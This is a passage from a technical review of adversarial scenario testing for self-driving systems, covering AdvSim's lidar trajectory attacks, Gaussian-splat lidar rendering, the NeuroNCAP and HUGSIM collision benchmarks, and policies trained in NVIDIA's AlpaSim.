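Suppose a beam in the recording crosses an empty lane and hits a wall at 40 m. The attack puts a car in the lane, where the beam would hit it at 15 m. The merged sweep keeps the shorter distance, min(40, 15) = 15 m. This also removes the point on the wall, so the car's shadow needs no separate step. If a parked truck already blocked the beam at 10 m, the result would be min(10, 15) = 10 m, and the car would stay hidden behind the truck.

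To remove a car recorded at 15 m, for example, step 1 empties its cell, which then counts as infinitely far away. If the background mesh has a wall at 40 m, the cell's new distance is min(∞, 40) = 40 m, which restores the wall behind the car.

This rule doesn't work for dropped beams. For example, the ray-drop network may predict that a beam will not return from the inserted car's windscreen. If the simulator leaves that cell empty before the merge, the minimum distance is the 40 m to the wall, and the wall shows through the car. A correct sweep would have no point there, so the software has to record that the car blocked the beam even when nothing came back. A single distance per cell also can't represent a beam that clips the edge of the car and then hits the wall, which gives two echoes on some lidars.

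### Choosing the trajectory

AdvSim describes the attacking vehicle's motion with a bicycle model. At each time step, the search can change the acceleration and the rate at which the path's curvature (1 divided by the turning radius) changes. It can also shift the vehicle's starting position, heading and speed within set bounds.

Wang and colleagues limit curvature to 0.2 per metre, acceleration and braking to 2 m/s², and sideways acceleration to 3 m/s². Sideways acceleration is speed squared times curvature (v²κ), so at 10 m/s a vehicle can't exceed a curvature of 0.03 per metre, a turning radius of about 33 m. The braking limit allows only gentle braking, since a car on a dry road can brake at 7 m/s² or more. The search therefore excludes a lead car that brakes hard, which is one of the more obvious dangers on a road.

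Before the search starts, a filter builds a list of allowed trajectories. It draws 200,000 random trajectories for the vehicle closest to the ego vehicle. It rejects any that leave the road or collide with another road user or with the ego vehicle's recorded path over six seconds. If fewer than 100 remain, it tries the next closest vehicle. During the search, the software replaces each proposed trajectory with the nearest one on the list.

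The loss has three parts:

ℒ = ℓ_IL + Σ_t ℓ_col(t) + Σ_t c_o(t)

The term ℓ_IL is the distance between the system's plan and the path the human drove. The term ℓ_col grows when the plan leads to a collision, and c_o penalises leaving the lane, hard acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration). Wang and colleagues dropped c_o for their main experiments because they cared most about collisions. On one of the systems they tested, using ℓ_IL and ℓ_col caused collisions in 32.0% of scenarios, compared with 29.5% for all three terms and 14.8% for ℓ_IL alone.

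AdvSim works with any black-box search method. The main results use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the losses seen so far and then tries a trajectory that looks damaging or differs from those already tried. Wang and colleagues also tried a genetic algorithm, random search and two methods that estimate gradients, but all of these caused fewer collisions than Bayesian optimisation.

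### How often the systems crashed

Wang and colleagues drew their scenarios from 5,000 recordings of city driving in North America. From each recording, they took the six seconds in which randomly chosen ego manoeuvres would most often have caused a collision, so the scenarios were difficult even before any attack. They tested four lidar-based systems on 409 scenarios held out from training. IL copies human driving directly. NMP predicts a map that assigns a penalty to each position. PLT is a modular system that weighs hand-designed safety penalties, and P3 predicts which parts of the road other road users will occupy.

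| System | Collisions within 5 s, recorded scenes | Collisions within 5 s, attacked scenes | Collisions within 3 s, attacked scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL | 20.4% | 25.2% | 8.9% |
| NMP | 14.5% | 42.2% | 14.2% |
| PLT | 12.1% | 31.6% | 5.5% |
| P3 | 8.5% | 32.0% | 3.9% |

The average collision rate rose from 13.9% to 32.8%, about 2.4 times the original. The paper's text gives the increase as over 200%, which doesn't match its table. IL had the smallest rise, but it was also the worst of the four without an attack.

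Most of these collisions happen late in the plan. P3's plans led to a collision within the first three seconds in only 3.9% of attacked scenes, and in another 28% during the last two seconds. A vehicle on the road would have replaced that plan many times by then. The test also seems harsh, because the first column shows that the systems' plans lead to a collision in up to a fifth of scenes that a human drove through safely.

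The attacks made detection worse as well as planning. NMP's average precision for vehicles fell from 81.7 to 72.7, and PLT's from 83.5 to 75.2. This supports Wang and colleagues' argument for attacking the whole system rather than a planner given perfect positions. But some of the drop could come from the simulated points. When Manivasagam and colleagues ran one detector on real sweeps and on LiDARsim's copies of them, its average precision was similar (75.2 and 77.9), but only 86.5% of the labelled objects were either found in both or missed in both. AdvSim edits less of each sweep, but the edited part includes the attacking vehicle. The published comparison has no run in which the software removes a car and puts it back in the same place, which would have measured the effect of editing alone.

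An attack on one system often works less well on another. Scenarios found against IL made P3 crash in 6.8% of cases, which is below P3's rate on the unaltered scenes. Scenarios found against P3 transferred better, causing collisions in 24.2% of cases for NMP and 22.2% for PLT. Adding more attacking vehicles didn't reliably make attacks more effective. P3's collision rate was 33.5% with two attackers but 26.9% with five, perhaps because the search has to coordinate more vehicles.

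Wang and colleagues then trained P3 further on attack scenarios generated from the training recordings, using the human's path as the correct answer, which is possible because the filter keeps that path free of collisions. P3's collision rate fell from 32.0% to 17.7% on the attacked test scenes and from 8.5% to 7.3% on the original scenes. But extra training on difficult recorded scenes, without any attacks, lowered the rate on attacked scenes to 21.1%, so most of the improvement didn't require simulation. The 17.7% appears to be the rate on scenarios found against the old version of P3, and a new search against the retrained version might find more collisions.

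### What a fixed ego path leaves untested

AdvSim keeps the ego vehicle on its recorded path when it edits the lidar data. This saves computing time because the software can simulate the background once and reuse it for every candidate trajectory.

The system plans only once, after one second of edited sweeps, and sees none of the attacking vehicle's next five seconds of driving. If the vehicle swerves in the third second, the system couldn't have reacted, however good its detector and planner were. The filter guarantees that a safe path existed, but not that a driver could have identified it after one second. Some of the collisions in the table may be of this kind.

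The test also can't show whether a system would brake once the danger became visible. The other road users don't react to the ego vehicle. In one example, P3 changes lanes to avoid a reversing bus, and a vehicle in the new lane hits it from behind. That vehicle was scripted, and a real driver might have slowed down. The true failure rate could be lower than AdvSim's because of replanning, or higher because errors accumulate.

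In 2020, Manivasagam and colleagues ran a small closed-loop test of a hand-designed manoeuvre, in which a car hidden behind a bus turned into the ego vehicle's lane. They used 110 variations of place and traffic, and also varied the ego vehicle's initial speed and the moment the hidden car set off. An improved version of NMP succeeded 90% of the time on average. The scenarios and planner differ too much from AdvSim's to compare the success rates, but the system in this test could at least respond to its sensor input.

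*ADV3D* (Sarva et al., 2023), from the self-driving company Waabi, used an automated search in closed-loop simulation to vary a vehicle's shape but not its motion. (Another attack named Adv3D, based on radiance fields, is unrelated.) Sarva and colleagues compressed a collection of 3D vehicle models into a few numbers that control features such as width and height. For each of 100 highway recordings, a Bayesian search tried up to 100 shapes for the nearest vehicle ahead, running the whole driving system in simulation for each shape.

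For the first of two lidar-based systems, the worst shapes lowered detection precision from 88.2 to 80.1. Average jerk rose from 0.331 to 0.401 m/s³, and average sideways acceleration rose from 0.194 to 0.265 m/s². Both are clear relative increases, but the ride remained gentle on average. An unusual body shape can therefore disturb a system's perception and driving, but the main results include no collision rates, so they don't show that it causes crashes.

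Sarva and colleagues also searched for shapes with the ego vehicle fixed to its recorded path, then tested those shapes in closed loop. The shapes had almost no effect on the first system (precision was 88.3 and jerk 0.337 m/s³). They didn't harm the second system's detection, but they raised its jerk to 0.424 m/s³, nearly as much as the shapes found in closed loop, which raised it to 0.431 m/s³. An open-loop search can therefore miss most of the harm that shapes could do in closed loop, though how much it misses depends on the system and the measure. It is an open question whether the same holds for trajectories, and Sarva and colleagues say their method's main limitation is that it doesn't optimise behaviour.

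Few trajectory attacks on lidar-based systems seem to have followed AdvSim. *AuthSim* (2025) reviewed generators of dangerous scenarios and still used the four-year-old AdvSim as its example for lidar-based systems. Most recent progress has been in rendering the sweeps.

### Lidar from Gaussians

To render lidar, *SplatAD* converts each ellipsoid's centre (x, y, z), measured from the sensor, into the lidar's own coordinates:

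φ = atan2(y, x),  ω = arcsin(z / r),  r = √(x² + y² + z²)

Here φ is the azimuth, ω the elevation and r the distance. The renderer then blends the ellipsoids along each beam, much as it does for a pixel. At the edge of an object, this can mix surfaces at different distances. If a beam grazes the side of a car at 15 m and then hits a wall at 40 m, with blend weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the average distance is 25 m. That would put a point in empty air ten metres behind the car. SplatAD avoids this by using the distance at which more than half the beam has been absorbed, here 15 m. Using the average instead doubled its error in the shape of the point cloud.

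NVIDIA's newer method, described in *Instant LiDAR* (Kang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), keeps the average but deletes a point when the distances it blends vary widely. In the example, their standard deviation is about 12 m, so the method would probably delete the point, leaving a gap at the car's edge instead of a false point.

Each ellipsoid in SplatAD carries a list of learned numbers. The renderer blends these along the beam and passes the result, with the beam's direction, to a small network that predicts intensity and ray drop. On three datasets, SplatAD predicted ray drop correctly for between 92.6% and 96.7% of beams, slightly better than NeuRAD, and rendered lidar up to 18 times as fast. However, every vehicle was in its recorded place in the scenes used for those scores. Unlike LiDARsim, SplatAD doesn't give its network distance as a direct input, so if a tester moves a car from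 60 m to 15 m, the car's ray drop may stay close to what the lidar recorded at 60 m.

Lidar also has a rolling shutter, which is slower than a camera's. A sweep takes about a tenth of a second, during which a car approaching at 30 m/s gets 3 m closer. SplatAD shifts the ellipsoids as it does for images, but corrects their distance as well as their direction. For a rerouted car, this correction must use the velocity from the new trajectory. Otherwise, the points would shift as if the car were still driving the recorded path.

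The rotation also creates a seam where the end of one turn meets its beginning. Beams on either side of the seam point in almost the same direction but fire a tenth of a second apart, so a car crossing the seam can appear twice in one sweep. *Unified Sensor Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a mechanism to its Gaussian renderer to handle this. Real sensors produce the double image, so a simulator that removes it gives cleaner data than a driving system would get on the road.

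### Keeping camera and lidar in agreement

AdvSim edits only lidar data, so a policy that also uses cameras would receive images showing an empty lane where the point cloud has a car. Testing such a policy requires a renderer that moves the car in both.

Real recordings don't quite fit a single model shared by the camera and lidar, because the two sensors are in different places and the calibration between them always has small errors. The images may put the edge of a car slightly to one side of where the lidar measured it. Turki, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SimULi*, point out that a shared model has to sacrifice either image quality or lidar accuracy. A tester can choose which to sacrifice by changing the weight on the depth error during fitting.

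SimULi, another NVIDIA system, gives each sensor its own set of ellipsoids. During fitting, an extra loss pulls each camera ellipsoid towards nearby lidar ellipsoids so that the two versions of a surface stay close. According to Turki and colleagues, this lowers average camera and depth errors by up to 40% compared with existing methods. Because lidar beams usually stop at a surface, SimULi also pushes the lidar ellipsoids to be either solid or empty. This should leave fewer of the half-transparent edges that produce points in mid-air.

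Both sets belong to the same vehicle box, so changing the box's trajectory moves the camera and lidar versions together. The extra loss encourages the two surfaces to match but doesn't force them to, so they can still differ slightly. Separate scores for image quality and lidar accuracy won't show this mismatch, and a policy that fuses the two sensors' data might be sensitive to it.

### How much simulated lidar changes a system's behaviour

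The most direct test of a lidar simulator is to run the same driving system on real and simulated sweeps of the same scene. Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Towards Zero Domain Gap* with 20 highway recordings, each 20 seconds long. They rebuilt every scene in a surfel-based simulator similar to LiDARsim but without the ray-drop network, and then corrected one flaw at a time. In the table, detection agreement scores the system's detections on simulated sweeps against its detections on real ones, and 1 is a perfect match. The last column gives the distance between the plans it made from real and simulated sweeps, measured five seconds ahead.

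| Version of the simulator | Detection agreement | Difference between plans |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.77 | 3.22 m |
| Other vehicles frozen during each sweep | 0.49 | 4.62 m |
| Beams without a real return deleted | 0.75 | 3.30 m |
| Real multiple echoes added | 0.79 | 2.71 m |
| Distances corrected | 0.88 | 1.80 m |
| Distances corrected and unreturned beams deleted | 0.93 | 0.92 m |

Freezing the other vehicles had the most harmful effect, as expected on a highway, where a car can travel 3 m during one sweep. Multiple echoes noticeably changed the plans even though they were only about 5% of the points. Ray drop on its own slightly increased the gap but helped a great deal once the distances were right, which suggests that a realistic pattern of missing points is of little use when the car has the wrong shape.

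Average scores hid much of this. In one comparison, a version of the simulator with better detection agreement had a larger difference in average precision. This is possible because a detector can make the same number of mistakes on two sets of sweeps but make different ones. The corrections also relied on the real sweep of each scene. A tester who sends a car down a new path has no such sweep, so they can't correct the car's points this way.

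Those figures are from 2023 and an older kind of simulator, but newer renderers still leave a large gap between results on real and rendered sweeps. In November 2026, Kang and colleagues tested a detector trained on real data on 24 sweeps from six scenes in the Waymo dataset. The renderers had not been given these sweeps, and no vehicle had been moved. The detector's average precision for vehicles was 0.671 on the real sweeps, 0.524 on those from Instant LiDAR, 0.445 with NVIDIA's NuRec and 0.438 with SplatAD. For pedestrians, it was 0.591, 0.336, 0.250 and 0.225, in the same order.

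Rendering alone thus lowered the detector's vehicle score by between 22% and 35%. AdvSim's attacks lowered the score of NMP's detector by 11%. The detectors and data differ, and 24 sweeps are a small sample, but anyone comparing attacked, rendered sweeps with real ones could easily attribute to the attack a drop caused by the renderer.

The detector did worse on NuRec's points than on Instant LiDAR's, even though NuRec's were closer to the real ones, with a combined error of 0.141 m against 0.276 m. Most points in a sweep lie on roads and buildings, so a renderer can have a low overall error and still get the few points on a car wrong. Instant LiDAR is also faster, reconstructing a Waymo scene in about a minute, while NuRec takes 80 minutes.

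Kang and colleagues also moved the virtual lidar 3 m to the left, using all 314 sweeps from the six scenes. Vehicle precision was 0.434 with Instant LiDAR, 0.258 with SplatAD and 0.247 with NuRec. No real sweep exists from that position, so some of the decline may reflect a harder view instead of worse rendering. A harder view can't explain the large differences between renderers, because all of them rendered the same view. An ego vehicle that changes lanes to escape an attack moves at least 3 m from its recorded path.

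## How do camera-based policies fare against attacks in reconstructed scenes?

Unlike AdvSim, the main tests of camera-based policies run in closed loop, so the policy can correct a bad plan as the attacking vehicle approaches. UniAD and VAD still crashed in most runs of NeuroNCAP, often into vehicles they had detected. Some newer policies were trained in a simulator and drive much better there, but most of the newer results come from tests without an attack.

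### Three collision courses

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, tests whether a car brakes or steers by itself to avoid a crash. A car gets full marks for avoiding the crash and partial marks for hitting the obstacle more slowly. Ljungbergh and colleagues modelled NeuroNCAP on that test and built 20 scenarios from 14 of the 150 nuScenes validation scenes.

In ten of the scenarios, the other car is stationary. In five more, an oncoming car has drifted into the ego vehicle's lane. Braking only softens the impact, so the policy has to swerve. In the last five, a car crosses from the side, and the policy can brake or steer slightly and pass in front of it.

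To build a scenario, the researchers remove every moving road user from the scene and bring one back as the attacking vehicle. They pick vehicles that the cameras recorded from close enough and from the right angles to render well. They exclude pedestrians because NeuRAD can render only rigid objects. As in Euro NCAP's tests, the attacking vehicle follows a fixed path and doesn't react to the ego vehicle.

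UniAD and VAD plan only three seconds ahead and the collision is due in about four, but the scenarios are lenient enough that a manoeuvre planned with less than three seconds left can still work. In the 100 runs of each stationary scenario, Ljungbergh and colleagues shift the car by 5 to 10 m along the road and 0.5 to 1.5 m sideways, and rotate it by 0.5 to 1 radian (29 to 57 degrees). Each policy is run 2,000 times across all the scenarios, but these runs are variations on only 20 situations.

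Each run gets a score out of five:

score = 5 if there is no collision
score = 4 × max(0, 1 − v_i / v_r) otherwise

Here v_i is the two vehicles' relative speed at impact, and v_r is what that speed would have been if the policy had done nothing. If braking reduces the impact speed from 10 m/s to 6 m/s, the policy scores 4 × (1 − 0.6) = 1.6. A very gentle collision scores almost 4, so avoiding the crash is worth at least one extra point.

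### Crashing into a car the policy has detected

Ljungbergh and colleagues ran UniAD and VAD with and without post-processing, the final optimisation step that UniAD applies to its plans. VAD normally has no such step, so they wrote a version for it. They also tested a simple braking rule that uses each policy's detections but ignores its plan. The averages weight the three types of scenario equally.

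| Driver | Average score | All collisions | Stationary | Frontal | Side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, no post-processing | 0.73 | 88.6% | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| VAD, no post-processing | 0.66 | 92.5% | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| UniAD, post-processing | 1.84 | 68.7% | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD, post-processing | 2.75 | 50.7% | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Braking rule, UniAD's detections | 2.65 | 69.9% | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |
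| Braking rule, VAD's detections | 2.67 | 68.7% | 6.0% | 100% | 100% |

Without post-processing, the policies hardly respond to an oncoming car. UniAD's average score in the frontal scenarios was 0.10, and the 1.6% of runs without a collision account for 0.08 of that. In nearly all the other runs, it must have hit the car at about the same speed as if it had done nothing.

The braking rule holds a constant speed until the detector finds an object in a corridor straight ahead. The corridor is 4 m wide and as long as the distance the ego vehicle covers in two seconds. The ego vehicle hit the stationary car in 9.6% of runs when it followed this rule with UniAD's detections, and in 87.8% when it followed UniAD's own unprocessed plans. Both methods used rendered images, so missed detections can't explain most of UniAD's crashes. In the accompanying videos, UniAD detects the attacking vehicle and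 plans a path straight through it, and keeps doing so as the gap closes.

Ljungbergh and colleagues blame the difference between the training data and the attacks. A planner trained to copy nuScenes drivers has few emergencies to learn from, and what VAD learned from its safety penalties evidently didn't carry over to these scenarios.

The braking rule does badly in the other two types. At 10 m/s, its corridor is 20 m long. An oncoming car at the same speed closes that gap in one second, and braking wouldn't prevent the crash anyway. The rule still cut the average frontal impact speed by about 45%, which is why its score is far above UniAD's. A car crossing from the side enters the corridor only at the last moment. Braking then may even leave the ego vehicle in that car's path when it would otherwise have got past.

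### How post-processing can steer into the obstacle

The optimiser's cost function penalises waypoints that stray from the original plan or lie near ground that UniAD predicts will be occupied. VAD doesn't predict occupied ground, so Ljungbergh and colleagues marked as occupied the places where it predicted other vehicles would go. They treated all of a vehicle's possible futures as equally likely, which probably exaggerates how much of the road is taken. This may partly explain why VAD did better than UniAD with post-processing, since marking more of the road as occupied keeps the planned path further from other vehicles.

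The step cut UniAD's collision rate in stationary scenarios from 87.8% to 34.8%, but the optimiser made some of the remaining collisions worse. It doesn't properly account for the size of the ego vehicle, so some corrections are too small and end in a glancing collision. It also moves each waypoint separately, without considering the path as a whole.

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s and its waypoints, half a second apart, lie 5, 10, 15 and 20 m ahead. The network predicts a stationary car around 12 m ahead. The optimiser pushes the 10 m waypoint back to 8 m and the 15 m waypoint forward to 17 m, to move both further from the car. The ego vehicle would now have to cover the 9 m between them in half a second, at 18 m/s, so the controller speeds up towards the car. The optimiser can also push waypoints to the wrong side, which turns the vehicle into the obstacle. Ljungbergh and colleagues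 saw UniAD steer into the attacking vehicle and accelerate just before impact.

### Newer policies on the same test

Researchers have since used NeuroNCAP to test newer policies. One is Reasoning-VLA, a vision-language-action model, in which a language model reads the camera images and helps produce the driving plan. *Reasoning-VLA* (2025) reports an average score of 2.25 and a collision rate of 59.4% for the model, well ahead of the earlier methods in its comparison. But VAD with post-processing had already reached 2.75 and 50.7%, and even the braking rule scored 2.65. These numbers come from separate studies, so small differences mean little, but a much larger model evidently hadn't solved the problem. Extra training on nuScenes clips slightly improved the model's results with stationary cars but made its overall results worse.

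*ImagiDrive* (2025) adds a loop in which the policy generates images of the likely future before it settles on a plan. In two comparisons, this raised the NeuroNCAP score by 0.62 and 0.38 and lowered the collision rate by 7.34% and 3.67%. *ColaVLA* (2025) also uses NeuroNCAP as its closed-loop test.

NeuroNCAP does not penalize braking when there is no obstacle. A policy that stopped needlessly would therefore do well in the stationary scenarios, and VAD is not penalized for overestimating how crowded the road is. A tester also needs to know whether the policy makes progress along its route.

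### Attackers that change their minds

In HUGSIM, the attacking vehicle can choose a new path during the run. Zhou and colleagues start by picking a grid of possible end states for it and joining each to its current state with a smooth curve, a spline. They drop the curves that a vehicle couldn't physically follow. The planner then predicts where the ego vehicle and the other inserted vehicles will go, based on their current motion, and gives each remaining candidate i a cost:

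C_total(i) = C_attack(i) + λ C_collision(i)

C_attack is the smallest distance between the attacking vehicle and the ego vehicle at any one moment, so a low value means a near miss or a hit. C_collision is the number of other vehicles that the attacker would come too close to, and λ is the weight on that count. The candidate with the lowest total is the most aggressive.

Suppose candidate A passes within 0.5 m of the ego vehicle but hits a third car, while B and C pass within 1.2 m and 4 m without hitting anything. With λ = 10, their costs are 10.5, 1.2 and 4, so the planner picks B. The tester can make the attack milder by having the planner choose at random among the k lowest-cost candidates. With k = 2, it would sometimes pick C, which the ego vehicle could avoid more easily.

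The tester can also change how often the attacker plans. If the ego vehicle brakes, an attacker that plans only once will probably pass in front of it, while one that replans can correct its aim. Replanning makes HUGSIM's attacks harder to dodge than NeuroNCAP's fixed paths, and it means nobody has to time the collision by hand. The planner doesn't need a detailed road map, which most of HUGSIM's scenes lack.

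HUGSIM's planner aims the attacking vehicle at where the ego vehicle seems to be going, without running the driving policy to find out which path would make it fail. This takes little enough computation to do during a run, but it may miss subtler attacks like those AdvSim found by scoring the policy's own plans. The planner's cost function also has no term for whether the ego vehicle can escape, so an aggressive attacker might cause a crash that no driver could avoid. AdvSim, by contrast, accepted only trajectories that left at least one safe path.

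### Four levels of difficulty

Zhou and colleagues used this planner in a benchmark of more than 400 scenarios, built from over 70 scenes in nuScenes, Waymo, KITTI-360 and PandaSet.

- Easy scenarios have static scenes or vehicles that replay their recorded motion.
- Medium ones put a stationary car ahead, a slower car, or a car that suddenly stops. In nuScenes scenes, the ordinary traffic can also give way.
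- Hard ones have a vehicle driving in reverse, a stationary car with another reversing in the next lane, or an oncoming car that tries to hit the ego vehicle.
- Extreme ones make that oncoming attacker plan more often and choose more aggressive paths, or have a car cut in suddenly, or send several reversing vehicles.

The results combine several measures in the HD-Score (HUGSIM Driving Score). At each time step t, the simulator calculates:

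HD_t = NC × DAC × (w₁ TTC + w₂ COM) / (w₁ + w₂)

NC is 1 if there is no collision, and DAC is 1 if the vehicle stays on drivable ground. Because the formula multiplies them, failing either one gives the step a score of 0. TTC drops to 0 if a collision is imminent, and COM drops to 0 if the ride is too rough. w₁ and w₂ weight these two terms. The final score is the average of HD_t over the run, multiplied by R_c, the share of the route the vehicle completed.

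A policy that drives perfectly for 40% of the route and then crashes scores about 0.4, while one that parks safely at the start scores almost zero. The braking rule that did well with NeuroNCAP's stationary cars would lose points here if it then stayed stopped behind them.

The third policy in the tests, LTF, is a version of an older network named TransFuser that uses only cameras. It learned to drive from another dataset, nuPlan. These are the HD-Scores averaged over the four datasets:

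| Policy | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.487 | 0.295 | 0.273 | 0.143 |
| VAD | 0.243 | 0.099 | 0.104 | 0.082 |
| LTF | 0.528 | 0.246 | 0.198 | 0.081 |

All three policies score much lower in the extreme scenarios than in the easy ones, but a good part of the drop appears in scenarios without attacks. LTF's score falls by 0.282 from easy to medium, where the main change is an ordinary obstacle or a slow car, and by another 0.165 from medium to extreme. VAD does slightly better in hard scenarios than in medium ones. Even in the easy scenarios, which have no hostile vehicles, the policies lose about half of the available score or more.

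The averages hide large differences between datasets. On KITTI-360, no policy scores above 0.08 even in easy scenarios. Its streets are narrow and full of parked cars, and its images look unlike those the policies trained on. Since the policies can hardly drive there without an attack, we can learn little about the attack's effect from their scores. The effect is clearer on PandaSet, at least for LTF, whose score falls from 0.871 in easy scenarios to 0.450 in medium, 0.331 in hard and 0.080 in extreme ones.

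UniAD copes best with the hard and extreme scenarios, which Zhou and colleagues credit to its post-processing. The same step makes its driving jerky, and its average comfort score falls from 0.828 in easy scenarios to 0.585 in extreme ones, while VAD's stays at 1. In some of the failures they describe, the policy detects the car ahead but doesn't react until it is very close, then attempts a sharp turn. Similar failures occurred in NeuroNCAP, which used a different renderer and less complete vehicle models.

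Some of the recorded collisions may be scoring errors. HUGSIM records a collision with another vehicle when its box overlaps the ego vehicle's. For walls, fences and plants, it counts the solid ellipsoids inside the ego vehicle's box, so a few misplaced ellipsoids could register as a crash. Lin and colleagues, who later trained policies in HUGSIM, found that it sometimes counts near misses as collisions because of reconstruction errors.

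### Training policies in the simulator

If a policy fails because its training data contain no emergencies, a simulator can supply some. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang et al., 2025) applies this idea to UniAD, VAD and LTF. It leaves each policy unchanged and adds two networks that correct its plans.

They first let the original policies drive in HUGSIM, with their plans randomly turned, stretched or shortened. HUGSIM rendered the results, which they scored with rule-based rewards. They trained an adapter on the best runs to propose corrections to a plan. They trained a value model on a wider set of runs, including collisions, to predict how well a corrected plan will turn out over the next 1.25 seconds in terms of progress, distance from the route, collisions and speeding. When the policy drives, the adapter proposes 20 versions of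 each plan and the value model picks one.

Lin and colleagues used 290 nuScenes scenes for training, then tested the policies on 70 ordinary Boston scenes held out from training and on ten scenes where inserted vehicles attack the ego vehicle. In the attack scenes, UniAD's HD-Score rose from 0.045 to 0.704, VAD's from 0.160 to 0.747 and LTF's from 0.242 to 0.563. In one example, a silver car cuts in from the right, and the adapted VAD brakes and lets it in.

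Those gains are large, and they come mostly from completing more of the route. UniAD completed 11.4% of the route before the change and 95.1% after it. Its non-collision score barely changed, from 0.762 to 0.768, and LTF's fell from 0.809 to 0.720. The non-collision score can stay flat or fall while route completion rises because it is an average over time steps, and a run that ends early contributes few of them. It also counts false collisions, most of which don't end the run. HUGSIM stops a run after a real collision, so route completion is probably the better guide, and it suggests that the adapted policies survive most of these attacks.

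I'd want more than ten scenes before reading much into the size of the gain.

The adapted UniAD and VAD did better in the attacked scenes than in the ordinary Boston scenes, where they scored 0.609 and 0.612, so the ten attacked scenes were probably easy apart from the attack. Much of the improvement depends on following the route. In a version of UniAD without the adapter, removing the route term from the value model cut route completion to 4.6%, while removing the collision term left it at 57.7%.

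The adapted policies were trained and tested in the same simulator, HUGSIM, so some of what they learned may apply only to its images, traffic or scoring. Lin and colleagues discarded training runs that strayed too far from the recorded path, because the images get worse there. They judged images realistic enough up to about 0.6 m to the side of that path, which is much less than a car moves when it swerves into the next lane.

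### AlpaSim and Odyssey

NVIDIA's AlpaSim is an open-source simulator that runs the driving policy, vehicle physics, traffic and renderer as separate programs. NVIDIA supplies more than 900 reconstructed scenarios with it. The default renderer is NuRec, but testers can replace it. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) replaces it with a generative model and keeps the rest of the simulator fixed.

AlpaSim uses the neural reconstruction only to render camera images. *OpenLongTail* (2026) explains that AlpaSim uses a separate ground mesh and map to determine whether the vehicle has collided, left the road or made progress. A stray ellipsoid in the reconstruction can still confuse the policy, but it shouldn't be counted as a crash, whereas in HUGSIM it might be.

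According to NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle Simulation and Validation*, the traffic models are configurable, so a tester could add an attacker. The best-known results come from a competition without an attacker, NVIDIA's 2026 *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge*, which ran teams' policies on private scenes. In the track with published results for several policies, the other vehicles replay the recording. A run scores zero if the policy causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 m or more from its route. Otherwise the score is min(p / 0.8, 1), where p is the policy's progress relative to the human driver's, so a policy that gets 60% as far as the human scores 0.75.

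Odyssey, also from 2026, tests longer drives along set navigation routes in reconstructed real scenes. The version reported here has 100 routes and traffic that doesn't react to the ego vehicle. Like the AlpaSim challenge, it tests ordinary driving. Of the four benchmarks, only NeuroNCAP and the upper levels of HUGSIM are designed to cause a collision.

Replayed traffic can still produce crashes because it doesn't react to the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle waits a few seconds longer at a junction than the human driver did, the car behind may follow its recorded path into it. This makes caution risky in a way it wouldn't be on a real road.

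### A production system retrained in AlpaSim

Lao Siji, which came third in the AlpaSim challenge, started as openpilot, a driver-assistance system already used on real roads. Openpilot keeps its lane and follows the car ahead but can't turn at junctions. *Lao Siji* adds a route input and trains about 5% of openpilot's parameters, leaving the image-processing network unchanged.

They let the policy drive in AlpaSim and recorded where it went wrong. When it drifted off its route, a teacher program with access to the map worked out a smooth path back, and the policy learned to copy it. A separate penalty pushed plans away from road edges and other vehicles, but only sideways. No part of the training on these drives taught the policy to slow down.

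Rules set the speed instead, using the lowest of the planned speed, the speed at which the vehicle can safely take the next bend, and the speed that keeps it clear of the car ahead. The last of these uses openpilot's original estimate of where that car is. When the developers removed it, collisions with vehicles ahead rose from 15 to 76 of the 433 test scenes. Training in the simulator had left that number at 15. This fits the NeuroNCAP results, where a braking rule that used the detections prevented crashes that happened when the vehicle followed the learned plan.

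The tests also exposed a problem with emergency braking in the simulator. When a plan requires more braking than the vehicle can deliver, AlpaSim's controller tries to reach the planned positions by steering, and the car spins. This happened in 32 of the 433 scenes when the developers sent Lao Siji's plans straight to the controller. An attack might make a policy plan very hard braking, so a tester could easily blame the policy for a spin that the controller caused.

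### Does the improvement carry over to another renderer?

Lao Siji never trained in HUGSIM, so it is a useful test of whether simulator training transfers. Its developers ran it on all three newer benchmarks, alongside openpilot and five other policies. AutoVLA is a vision-language-action model, DrivoR scores candidate paths, and WA-JEPA uses a learned model of how scenes develop. The challenge organisers trained py123d_garage, a TransFuser model, in AlpaSim.

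| Policy | Trained in AlpaSim | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | No | 0.119 | 0.327 | 4.6 |
| AutoVLA | No | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 |
| DrivoR | No | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 |
| WA-JEPA | No | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 |
| openpilot | No | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 |
| py123d_garage | Yes | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 |
| Lao Siji | Yes | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 |

The training helped outside AlpaSim. On HUGSIM, which uses different scenes and a different renderer, Lao Siji's score is about two and a half times openpilot's. Its image network stayed frozen during training, so the higher score probably didn't come from learning the look of NuRec's images.

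Lao Siji beats WA-JEPA by 0.907 to 0.331 in AlpaSim, but the two are level in HUGSIM. WA-JEPA had no prior exposure to either simulator, so much of the gap in AlpaSim may reflect Lao Siji's familiarity with AlpaSim rather than better driving. The renderer could also help explain why the results differ between simulators, but so could the benchmarks' different cameras, traffic, routes and scoring. Isolating the renderer's effect would require a test that changes nothing else.

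On Odyssey, the two policies trained in AlpaSim lead again, but differences in training data and inputs complicate the comparison. Lao Siji was trained on recordings that supply 68 of Odyssey's 100 routes. Its developers found no sign that it did better on those routes, but their margin of error was too wide to rule this out. Only py123d_garage receives target points from the recorded route.

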